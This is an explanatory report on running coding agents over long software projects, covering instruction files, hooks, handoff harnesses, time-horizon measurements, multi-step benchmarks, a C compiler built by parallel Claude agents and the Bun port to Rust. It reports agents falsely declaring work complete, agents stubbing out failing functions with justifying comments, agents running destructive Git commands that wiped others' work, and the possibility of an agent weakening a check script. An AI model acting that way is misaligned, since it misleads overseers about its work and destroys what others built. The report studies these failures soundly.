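# Coding agents on long software projects, and the rules that build up around them

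## What a coding agent is and how a project instructs it

A coding agent is a large language model that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands, and acts on the results until it judges a task done. It makes and tests changes itself, whereas a chatbot relies on a person to paste in its code and try it. The AI company Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, in nearly the same terms in its *Claude Code Docs*.

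Coding agents are new. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues, 2026) traces the first wave of interest to a demonstration of an agent named Devin in March 2024 and dates considerable adoption only to 2025. Developers first used agents mostly for small jobs, such as fixing one bug. Some now run agents on a single project for weeks or months, across thousands of separate runs, and steer them with written rules and automated checks kept in the project.

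### The loop

The model produces only text, and a program around it carries out the commands in that text. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why invoices for Japanese customers have the wrong date. The program sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model outputs a command, such as a search for "invoice date". The program runs the search and returns the matching lines. The model's next command opens one of the files, and the one after that edits it. The model then issues a command to run the tests. One fails, the program sends back the error message, and the model writes another edit. The loop stops when the model replies without a command.

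The bug may not be fixed by then. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) writes that models mark their own work as finished more often than they should, and he lists this weak self-checking among the main obstacles to long unattended work.

Engineers use the word harness for everything around the model that shapes its work: the instructions, tools, permissions and checks, and the program that starts it. A session is one continuous run of an agent.

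### Why a long project does not fit in one session

Everything the model uses during a session has to fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Vendors measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In autumn 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed windows of a million tokens for its new models Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. That is the length of several long novels, but every file the agent opens and every page of test output takes up space, and a run of a day or more will fill the window. According to Osmani, quality drops as the window fills, well before it reaches the limit.

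The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary to free space for further work. A correction that the developer typed in the third hour survives only if the summary includes it, whereas Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after each compaction, according to Anthropic's glossary. Osmani reports that Anthropic found compaction insufficient for very long jobs, so its engineers had the harness end the session and start a new one from a structured handoff file.

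A new session starts with no memory of earlier ones except what files or tools supply. An agent can "forget" a rule in two ways. The rule may be missing from the context window, because nobody wrote it down or because compaction removed it, or the model may have the full text and not follow it. Better files and summaries help with the first problem but do much less for the second, so projects add safeguards that do not depend on the model.

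### One rule, several layers

Suppose a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history, contains 14 skills. Each skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task. The README, the front page for human readers, includes a count of the skills. A developer asks an agent to add a skill for database migrations. The count should then change from 14 to 15, and the project has a rule for that: "Update the skill count when you add a skill." The project can put this rule in several places.

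The instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, takes effect first, because the harness loads it when a session starts. Claude Code collects these files from the directory where the user starts it and every directory above, and joins them without letting one override another. In such a file, the rule about the skill count is a prose rule, meaning a rule in ordinary language that works only if the model follows it. Anthropic describes the files in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration". It advises keeping each under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence, and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

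Following the rule takes the agent almost no effort. If the agent forgets, nothing stops the commit (a recorded set of changes), and the README still gives 14 skills when the folder holds 15. The README is now stale documentation, text that was true when somebody wrote it but no longer matches the project. If an agent in a later session adds another skill and follows the rule by raising the number by one, the README will still be wrong, because it will give 15 skills when there are 16.

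The harness loads a skill's full text during a task, and only when the user invokes the skill or the model finds it relevant to the request. For this reason, Anthropic recommends moving multi-step procedures out of the instruction file and into skills. Our repository could have a skill for adding skills, with the README update as its last step. The model would then read the reminder shortly before needing it, instead of an hour earlier among a hundred other lines. The skill is still prose, so the model may fail to load it, or load it and skip the last step.

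Hooks are scripts that run automatically before or after an agent's action. In Claude Code, a hook that runs before an action can block it regardless of what the model decides, and one that runs after an edit can recount the folder and return a message that the README is out of date. Osmani recommends using hooks to run type checks, which find mismatched kinds of data, and lint checks, which find breaches of style, so that failures go straight back to the agent. Hooks can also fail or be bypassed. In November 2026 Anthropic added a setting for developers who build on its agent toolkit that makes a crashed hook block the action instead of letting it run. Claude Code also has a bare mode, which Anthropic recommends for scripted runs, that starts without hooks or CLAUDE.md. A hook in one vendor's tool also does nothing when a person makes the same edit by hand.

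The check at commit covers more of these cases. Git, the program most projects use to record changes, can run a script before it accepts a commit and refuse the commit if the script reports an error. Here the script compares the number of skills in the folder with the number given in the README. When the agent again forgets to update the README and tries to commit, Git refuses, and the script prints that the README gives 14 and the folder holds 15. The agent sees this message in the output of its commit command, so it corrects the number and commits again, after a delay of a few seconds.

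A script of this sort is a code check, a program that detects or blocks a violation even if the model ignores the rule. But anyone can skip git's local check with a flag, so careful projects run the same script again on a server, along with the tests, when somebody opens a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review before it joins the project). A human or agent reviewer reads the change last.

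Not every rule should become a script, because a script needs a condition that a program can decide. "Do not add a skill that duplicates an existing one" is hard to state that way. Scripts also break. If someone rewrites the README to read "fifteen skills", a script that looks for digits will reject valid commits, and an agent with permission to edit the script can make the error disappear by weakening it. For the skill count, it is simpler to delete the number from the README or have a program generate it, so that the rule is no longer needed. Rules, checks and design choices like this one are all governance mechanisms, because they keep agents productive while limiting the harm from their failures.

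### How the instruction files arose

At first, each vendor chose its own file name. HackerNoon's *The Complete Guide to AI Agent Memory Files* lists .cursorrules for the editor Cursor, copilot-instructions.md for GitHub Copilot and a rules folder for Windsurf, all with nearly identical contents. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, looked for CLAUDE.md. AGENTS.md, an open format tied to no particular tool, was an attempt to end the copying. OpenAI's agent Codex reads it, and Mohsenimofidi and colleagues note that it has since become a project of the Agentic AI Foundation.

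Projects moved towards the shared AGENTS.md format faster than Anthropic did. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories and found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file in 26.3% of them. Among projects that first adopted such a file between January and August 2025, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md, compared with 17.1% of those that did so from May 2026. Many projects kept both files, usually with a CLAUDE.md that did little more than point to AGENTS.md.

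Keeping the same instructions under two filenames was a nuisance in large repositories. In August 2026 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, wrote that he might ban Claude Code until it read AGENTS.md. According to Shopifreaks' *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke says he may ban Claude Code* (2026), he complained that in a repository shared by thousands of developers, some directory always ended up with one file and not the other. Anthropic had closed a request for AGENTS.md support as not planned. It added support on 18 September, less than a month after Lütke's post, and five days later extended it to customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services.

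By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it, and a private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. A developer who adds a few personal notes in that file therefore stops Claude Code from reading the shared rules in their own sessions, unless they change a setting. Controlled studies of whether any of these files improve an agent's work have had mixed results so far, according to Zarzycki.

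### How long agents can work alone

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an agent completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, the evaluators first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, then run the agent on the tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

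p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's chance of success, and β the steepness of the decline. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the horizon. If β were 1, the agent would reach 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as h, which matters a good deal to anyone who plans to leave it unattended.

In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours. It added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so the figure is only a lower bound. The 16 hours refer to how long the tasks take a human, and an agent may need far fewer hours or more. Osmani, by contrast, cites an agent's running time. Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in its internal tests, which shows that an agent kept going but not how often such runs succeed.

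The horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

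On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that progress remains exponential on some capabilities, but that models do worse where the work calls for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

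The sharpest criticism, in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concerns ordinary work. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about use inside their own companies, Naam argues that agents there manage far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, partly because benchmarks favour tasks a machine can score. His evidence is limited to what two companies chose to publish, but the objection fits long software projects rather well, since much of what matters in them, such as whether people can still maintain the code next year, can't be scored automatically. Even a generous horizon is only the length of a single task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A project of several months involves thousands of tasks, and mistakes from each session stay in the repository, where the next session builds on them.

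### Where the evidence comes from

Few long projects run by agents have left a record detailed enough to study. The rest of this report examines nine cases in which somebody documented what agents did in a project or an incident, or measured agents' instructions and behaviour across many projects or trials. Most of the cases date from 2026. Choosing documented cases favours people who write things down, and some of them sell the agents they write about.

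Accounts of single projects are the best source on how a particular failure led to a particular rule, but the writer has usually also run the project and seldom has results without the rule to compare against. Surveys of public repositories cover thousands of projects and show what their instruction files contain, but not whether any agent obeyed them. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of an instruction file, though usually on tasks far shorter than the projects people write such files for. Incident reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often. Because models change within months, a failure recorded with one model may be rare with its successor, so every result should include the model's name and date.

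## Passing work from one session to the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) describes a harness in which each session leaves written notes for the next. The post compares an agent's sessions to shifts on a software team where every engineer arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift.

### The initializer and the progress file

Anthropic's engineers asked Claude to build entire web applications, and it often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session then began with undocumented, half-finished code, and the agent spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to run again. Late in a project, an agent would see that much of the app already worked and declare the whole job done. Agents also marked features as complete without trying them as a user would. They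 ran unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, or sent requests straight to the server, and both can succeed even when a button on the page doesn't work.

The harness gives the agent one prompt for the first session and another for every later one. In the first session, the agent acts as an initializer and builds none of the features. It writes a script that starts the application (init.sh), a progress file (claude-progress.txt) and a list of features to build, then makes the first Git commit. In one test project, a clone of the chat website claude.ai, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at the start, according to *The Discipline Layer*, an account of the method by the software vendor Maxim AI. The list is in JSON, a strict format for structured data. AI Engineer, in a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, reports that the team preferred JSON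 because the models were less likely to overwrite it.

Suppose 60 of 200 features pass when a new session starts. The agent checks which directory it is in, then reads the progress file, the feature list and the last 20 commit messages. It runs init.sh to start the app and tries something basic, such as sending a chat message. If that fails, the previous session left the app broken, and the agent repairs it before adding anything. Otherwise it picks the most important feature that still fails, say renaming a conversation, and writes the code. It then uses a browser automation tool to open the app, rename a conversation and reload the page to check that the new name is still there. It may change the feature's "passes" field from false to true only after this check succeeds. It commits the work with a descriptive message, adds a few lines to the progress file and stops.

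The next agent finds 139 features that still fail, so it is unlikely to conclude that the project is complete. Limiting each session to one feature leaves room in the context window to finish that feature and write it up.

The method still depends on the agent changing "false" to "true" only after a real test. Anthropic forbade agents to remove or rewrite entries in the list, but that rule is only a written instruction. A script could compare the list with the last commit and reject any edit outside the "passes" field, though it could not detect whether the agent had opened the browser. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a harness for building the software that trains AI models, relies less on the agent's own report because it attaches executable gates to its milestones. The early gates require exact reproduction of reference results. Browser tests can also miss problems. Claude could not see the browser's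 own pop-up alerts through the automation tool, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

Anthropic offered all this as practical advice and did not report success rates for the same projects with and without the harness. It also left open whether separate agents for testing would do better than a single agent doing everything.

### Separate agents to build and to judge

Four months later the company tried separate agents. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of its Labs team, reports that agents praise their own work even when a person would find it mediocre. A separate evaluator is also a language model and is just as inclined to be generous towards a model's output, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder criticise its own work.

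His harness has a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It deliberately leaves out technical detail, because a wrong detail would lead to errors in everything that follows. The generator builds one feature at a time, in sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two write files for each other to read until they agree on a "sprint contract". One contract, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running application and grades it for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of what went wrong.

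Anthropic had this harness and a single agent each build a program for making simple retro video games, using Claude Opus 4.5. *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, with editors for levels and characters, but the game did not respond to the controls. Rajasekaran could play the game in the full harness's version, although his character sank into a platform and a wall he couldn't jump over blocked the level.

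The difference between a broken game and a playable one is large, but this was one pair of runs, and the designer of the harness judged both. The planner had also expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints. A single agent with $200 to spend and instructions to keep improving the game might have fixed the controls too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator and how much from working 18 times as long.

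The evaluator took several rounds to tune. In early runs it found real problems, dismissed them as minor, and approved the sprint. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt until its grades seemed reasonable to him. It still missed bugs in parts of the program it had not explored. He had first tried the method on visual design, where he ran 5 to 15 rounds per website and regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

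### When the reasons for a harness expire

The November harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Anthropic's engineers called this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, because the same agent carried on from the shortened history and still rushed to finish. The engineers therefore used the context resets mentioned earlier, in which a fresh agent starts from a handoff file. The resets worked but used extra tokens and time.

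When they ran the same harness on Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone. Anthropic's April 2026 post *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Rajasekaran dropped the resets from his harness and ran the agents in one continuous session with ordinary compaction.

Rajasekaran removed the sprints next. He was trying to simplify the harness when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. He first cut many components at once, but couldn't reproduce the earlier quality or tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so he started again and removed one component at a time. The new model built coherently for more than two hours without sprints. Without the planner, it started coding straight away and produced an app with fewer features, so he kept the planner. He also kept the evaluator, but had it grade the app at the end of the build instead of after every sprint.

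This simpler harness produced a browser-based music production program in about 4 hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. According to Anthropic, an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks the current model cannot do reliably alone, and those tasks change with every model release.

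An outdated assumption can also be dangerous. Engineers often give an agent an access token with narrow permissions, assuming this limits the harm it can do. Anthropic points out that this, too, is a guess about what Claude cannot do, and that it becomes less reliable as Claude improves. Its hosted service for long-running agents therefore keeps tokens out of reach of the environment where the agent's code runs. The service also stores a full log of events outside the context window, so that a later harness can recover details that a summary left out. Rules in a project's own files can also outlast their purpose, and one repository discussed later in this report kept a record of this happening.

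### A test with up to fifteen steps

Anthropic's demonstrations end when the application runs, but on a real project somebody then asks for changes. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests how agents handle those later requests. Its benchmark, built at the company Klavis AI and released in November 2026, has 69 tasks with 574 requests in total. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, and each request starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. The agent has 2 to 4 hours per request.

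In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to 5.5. Version 5.3 adds a separate type for whole numbers, which changes the results of some calculations, so the agent has to change behaviour that was correct in the previous step without breaking the rest. A hidden program, the verifier, grades each step, usually with tests of both new and old behaviour. A run solves its task only if every step gets full credit. Most tasks also ask the agent to keep a handoff note, much like Anthropic's progress file.

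Nine models each attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but solved the whole task in only 18.5% of runs. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the whole task in 17.8% of runs, a difference well within the margin of error, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 6.9%. Of the 69 tasks, 38 went unsolved in every attempt by every model. Version upgrades such as the Lua task were the hardest kind, with 16 of the 20 never solved.

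An agent can do well on individual steps but badly on whole tasks because it must pass every step to complete a task. If the steps are independent and it passes each with probability p, it passes all n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of passing one step | All of 5 steps | All of 8 steps | All of 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.8% | 6% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 43% | 21% |
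| 95% | 77% | 66% | 46% |
| 99% | 95% | 92% | 86% |

Reliability that sounds excellent for a single request is therefore poor for a long chain of them. By the same formula, an agent that succeeds in 99.9% of sessions has only a 37% chance of completing a thousand without a failure.

Real steps are not independent. If they were, Opus 5.5, which passed 56.8% of steps, would have solved about 1% of eight-step chains, the median length. It solved 18.5% of all tasks, with its successes concentrated in some runs. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and 14.1% of those that followed a failure.

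Inherited errors probably account for part of the gap between 70.2% and 14.1%. In a task on BoringSSL, an encryption library, later steps call functions that the agent wrote in the first step, and the verifier tests those functions again. A mistake in them can make every later step fail until the agent repairs it. Old code can also mislead the agent about what is correct. In a task on PDAL, a library for processing 3D point data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release produced it too, and stopped with more than three hours left.

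But some projects are harder than others. If an agent passed every step in half the projects and failed every step in the rest, each result after the first step would match the one before it, even if no errors carried over. To measure how much failure is inherited, researchers would have to start each step from a correct reference solution and see how much better the agent does. Zeng and colleagues leave that experiment to future work. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 chains of bug fixes, calls these inherited failures "chain errors" because they come from the state the agent left behind, not from the difficulty of the current bug.

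### Stopping early and reporting success

Agents using models a year newer still declared work finished too soon. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort the agents' final reports into these groups without knowing which model wrote them or whether the step had passed. A repeat on about 200 reports gave the same label 94.5% of the time.

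An agent's report of success was therefore weak evidence that a step was complete. The verifier failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without reservations, compared with 65% of all steps. Opus 5.5 was more reliable, with corresponding rates of 26% and 43%.

Passing and failing runs on the same step differed mainly in what the agent checked its work against. The passing runs were not noticeably longer. In failed runs, agents often wrote tests from their own reading of the specification, so if they misread it, the tests confirmed the mistake. In a successful run on a task involving TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Opus 5.5 built an independent test suite from material already on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. The C compiler in the next section shows how much an agent can gain from comparing its work with an existing program.

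Full credit is a harsh standard, since people use software with known bugs every day. A single wrong answer among thousands of test cases can fail a step. In the 18 optimization tasks, the agent also had to speed up the code more than the reference solution did, and 88.2% of the failed steps there produced correct output but ran too slowly. A run that misses full credit, as 81.5% of Opus 5.5's did, can still produce useful software.

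However, the verifiers test a program only through its commands, network messages or files, apart from a few checks of explicit rules such as which language to use. Badly organised code does not directly lower the score, although it may make the agent's next step harder. The benchmark did not measure whether a person could take over the code after step 15. The agents also worked without a reviewer or a separate evaluator, so the scores do not show what a more elaborate harness could achieve.

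### Repeated loops of planning, building and testing

*Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes such a harness, built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It repeatedly runs an existing coding agent in three roles. A planner chooses a small piece of work that repairs known problems and adds something new. A developer builds it, and a tester examines the result. Only the developer may change the software, which stays frozen during testing so that the tester cannot repair what it is supposed to judge.

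Each loop passes on two things,

(Aₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁) → (Aₜ, Eₜ),

where A is the software and E the evidence about it: which behaviour the tester has confirmed, which claims lack support and which failures remain. Anthropic's feature list and progress file do a similar job, but here the evidence comes from an agent that did not write the code.

Yan and colleagues compared three loops with a single pass by the same agent and model. They used 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, in which agents build playable games; 15 very long programming tasks from FrontierSWE; and ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation.

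| Agent and model | GameCraft-Bench score | FrontierSWE mean reward | ProgramBench, hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 49.6 → 71.5 | 0.31 → 0.54 | 60.4% → 66.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.9 → 49.0 | 0.23 → 0.31 | 45.3% → 57.6% |
| Pi, MiniMax-M3 | 42.2 → 58.8 | 0.26 → 0.55 | 35.8% → 52.7% |

Every combination improved. The headline average relative gain of 52.25% is harder to interpret because, for FrontierSWE, it uses a win rate against the other configurations in the comparison, and that rate depends on which configurations are included. The three-loop version with GPT-5.5 had a win rate of 71% in one group and 39% in another, which included its own later versions.

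Three loops also involve far more work than one pass, which makes the scores hard to compare, as with Anthropic's $9 and $200 runs. Unlike Anthropic, Yan and colleagues tested the effect of the extra work. They told the plain GPT-5.5 agent to continue for a second and a third pass on the games, and its score rose from 49.6 to 58.2, so about 9 of the 22 points came from the extra passes. Two loops of the new harness scored 64.8 and used fewer tokens per task than the three plain passes (5.7 million against 6.3 million).

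The tester accounts for only part of the harness's advantage. The harness was already 10 points ahead of a single plain pass after the first loop, and the tester doesn't report until that loop is finished. That early lead presumably comes from the plan and from the developer's instructions to test after every change. In a separate trial, hiding the tester's evidence from the planner lowered the three-loop score by 6.3 points. Keeping the first plan throughout lowered it by 8.1, and rebuilding the game from nothing in each loop lowered it by 7.9.

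More loops do not always help. MiniMax-M3 did slightly worse on ProgramBench after the third loop than after the second. The results also depend on what counts as success. Passing an average of 66.5% of hidden tests is a clear improvement on 60.4%, but a program that passed 66.5% of its tests would get no credit under the rules of Multi-step SWE. Yan and colleagues also did not run their harness on a chain of changing requests, where a separate tester might catch some of the false reports of success.

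The longest of their runs is closer to an ordinary project. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness spent several days building *Fusepoint*, a shooter in which the player has five minutes to defuse a bomb. People stepped in only to restore network or API access. After 70 loops, the agents had recorded 81 issues and closed 65 of them. They had reopened 17, about one in five of those recorded, after a later change broke something the tester had already confirmed. The number of open issues grew during early construction and began to fall only as the agents added fewer features.

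Yan and colleagues describe the result as a complete, playable game, but they had no version built without the harness to compare it with. The issue count covers only the problems the tester noticed. The requirements also stayed the same across all the loops, so the agents never had to give up a design that earlier requests had depended on. The Lua task requires this when version 5.3 changes how numbers work.

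## A C compiler and the Bun port, checked against existing programs

When an agent misreads a specification, the tests it writes often contain the same mistake, as happened in many failed runs in Multi-step SWE. The mistake is much easier to find if a working program already does the same job, because anyone can run both programs on the same input and compare the results.

Two large projects of 2026 relied on comparisons of this kind. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. They could compare it with GCC, a free compiler that programmers have used for decades. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. They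 could check their work against the old source code and a large test suite. Carlini and Sumner both work at Anthropic, which sells the models and bought Bun in December 2025.

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Fable 5, before its release |
| Agents at once | 16 | about 64 at peak |
| Duration | two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions | 11 days, about 50 workflows |
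| Cost at API prices | just under $20,000 | about $165,000 |
| Output | 100,000 lines of Rust | about 1 million added lines |
| Standard of comparison | compiler test suites and GCC | Bun's own tests and its Zig code |

### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

Carlini ran each agent in an endless loop. Whenever a session ended, a short script started another with the same prompt, which told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and decide what to do next. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed the shell running the script.

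Each agent had its own container, an isolated environment with a separate copy of the repository, and no agent directed the others. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file, which served as a lock, to a shared folder, with a name such as parse_if_statement.txt. If two agents claimed the same task at once, Git accepted the first agent's file and rejected the second's, because the second agent's copy of the repository was out of date. The second agent then fetched the latest version, saw the lock and picked another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed the result and deleted its lock file. Changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved these conflicts themselves.

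Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. Agents kept progress files, as in Anthropic's earlier harness, but an agent starting a new session still had to work out the state of the project. To save context, he limited test output to a few lines and sent the details to a log file. Agents also could not keep track of time and would run tests for hours, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run, so it could tell when a change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered more of the suite.

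A few agents had special jobs. One merged duplicate code, since models often write a function that the project already has. Others worked on the compiler's speed, its documentation or its overall design.

### Using GCC to find faults

The work was easy to share while hundreds of independent tests were failing, since each agent could take a different one. Later, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project. The agents could no longer divide the work this way when they reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is in effect one enormous test, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

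Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the fault was somewhere in the selection, and the agent could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. With one bad file among 64, halving the group each time takes six more builds. Each agent drew a different selection, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again.

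Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. Halving can miss these because the failure disappears when the two files are in different halves. The project also used delta debugging, which tries removing different combinations of files and keeps each removal that doesn't stop the failure, until only the files needed to cause it remain.

### A 99% pass rate and what it missed

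The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It could also build the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed about 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. The agents had no internet access while they wrote the compiler.

Carlini also reported the compiler's defects. It could not compile some projects, and even with all its optimizations on, it produced less efficient code than GCC did with its own off. Its code for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors took up more than 60 KB, over the limit of 32 KB, so it called GCC for that stage. The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, and Carlini's demonstration used GCC's versions instead. According to the README of the public repository, Anthropic's *CCC*, both are implemented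 and the compiler can produce finished programs without any outside tools. Carlini let the agents continue after his post, so this may reflect later progress, but the agents wrote all but one paragraph of that README.

Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini set up automatic tests for each commit, with stricter rules against breaking existing code. These helped keep bad changes out of the project, but the agent still had to be capable of writing good ones. After trying hard to fix the other defects, Carlini still listed such breakage among the remaining problems.

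More seriously, the new compiler miscompiled some randomly generated test programs. A miscompiled program may run without any error message and give the wrong answer. In results that John Regehr (2026) discusses, the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 C programs generated by the testing tool Csmith and 5 of 101 generated by a similar tool, YARPGen.

The 99% pass rate and the 14% failure rate can both be right because the agents had spent two weeks working towards fixed test suites, whereas the random programs contained combinations for which nobody had written a test. Random programs are also much odder than the ones people write, so the result doesn't mean that one in seven ordinary programs would go wrong. Regehr rates the compiler above a student project and far below GCC. GCC was a good enough standard to check against, but the agents needed more varied test programs. They could have found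 many of these errors themselves by compiling random programs with both GCC and their own compiler and comparing the output.

These are the limits of Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had produced a working compiler that could not build any large real project. Carlini judged that the new compiler came close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do, but this is only weak evidence of what later models from Anthropic and others can do.

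### Porting Bun by written rules

Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Many of its bugs came from how it handled memory. Zig programmers must release each piece of memory exactly once, and a mistake can crash the program or make it use more and more memory. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes and adds much of the cleanup automatically. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need about a year to rewrite its 535,496 lines of Zig by hand.

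He chose a mechanical port, in which each Zig file became a Rust file with the same structure and behaviour. Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and tests Bun from the outside, so the same tests could check both versions.

Before any translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a file of rules, PORTING.md. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI* that the file was 600 lines long, and quotes several of its rules. The rules barred agents from using Rust's standard modules for files and networking, because Bun makes its own system calls. Agents could rearrange code that the Rust compiler rejected, but had to leave a comment marked "PORT NOTE" to explain the difference to anyone comparing the two versions. A second file covered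 lifetimes, Rust's term for how long a reference to a piece of memory stays valid. Agents traced how Bun used each field of its data structures and proposed lifetimes for the difficult ones, and two other agents checked each proposal.

Sumner tried the process on three files, then started it on all 1,448. About two minutes later, one agent ran "git stash", a command that sets aside every uncommitted change in a folder. Another restored stashed changes, and then an agent ran a "hard reset", which discards uncommitted changes. Because the agents shared a folder, those changes included other agents' work. Carlini's agents each had their own copy of the repository, but 64 copies of Bun's repository would have filled the disk. Sumner had Claude add a rule to the workflow against any Git command that did not commit a specific file. He then divided the agents among four copies of the repository,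 16 to each.

A workflow here is a scripted loop that gives tasks to agents and passes on their results. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a pipe, a channel between two programs. The library finishes closing it a moment later, but Rust would already have freed the pipe's memory, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust's compiler cannot check what a C library does, but a reviewer caught the error before the merge.

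### From 16,000 errors to a passing suite

The agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked at first. After they had resolved circular dependencies between components, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The workflow saved these to files, grouped them by component and assigned them to agents.

When told to get every component to compile, some agents replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins and wrote suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

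The test suite caused a different problem because all the agents shared one machine, and some tests open as many network connections as the machine allows, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner wrote that this called for "stronger isolation than 'please'", and he used a Linux feature that caps each process's memory and processor time. The machine still crashed several times.

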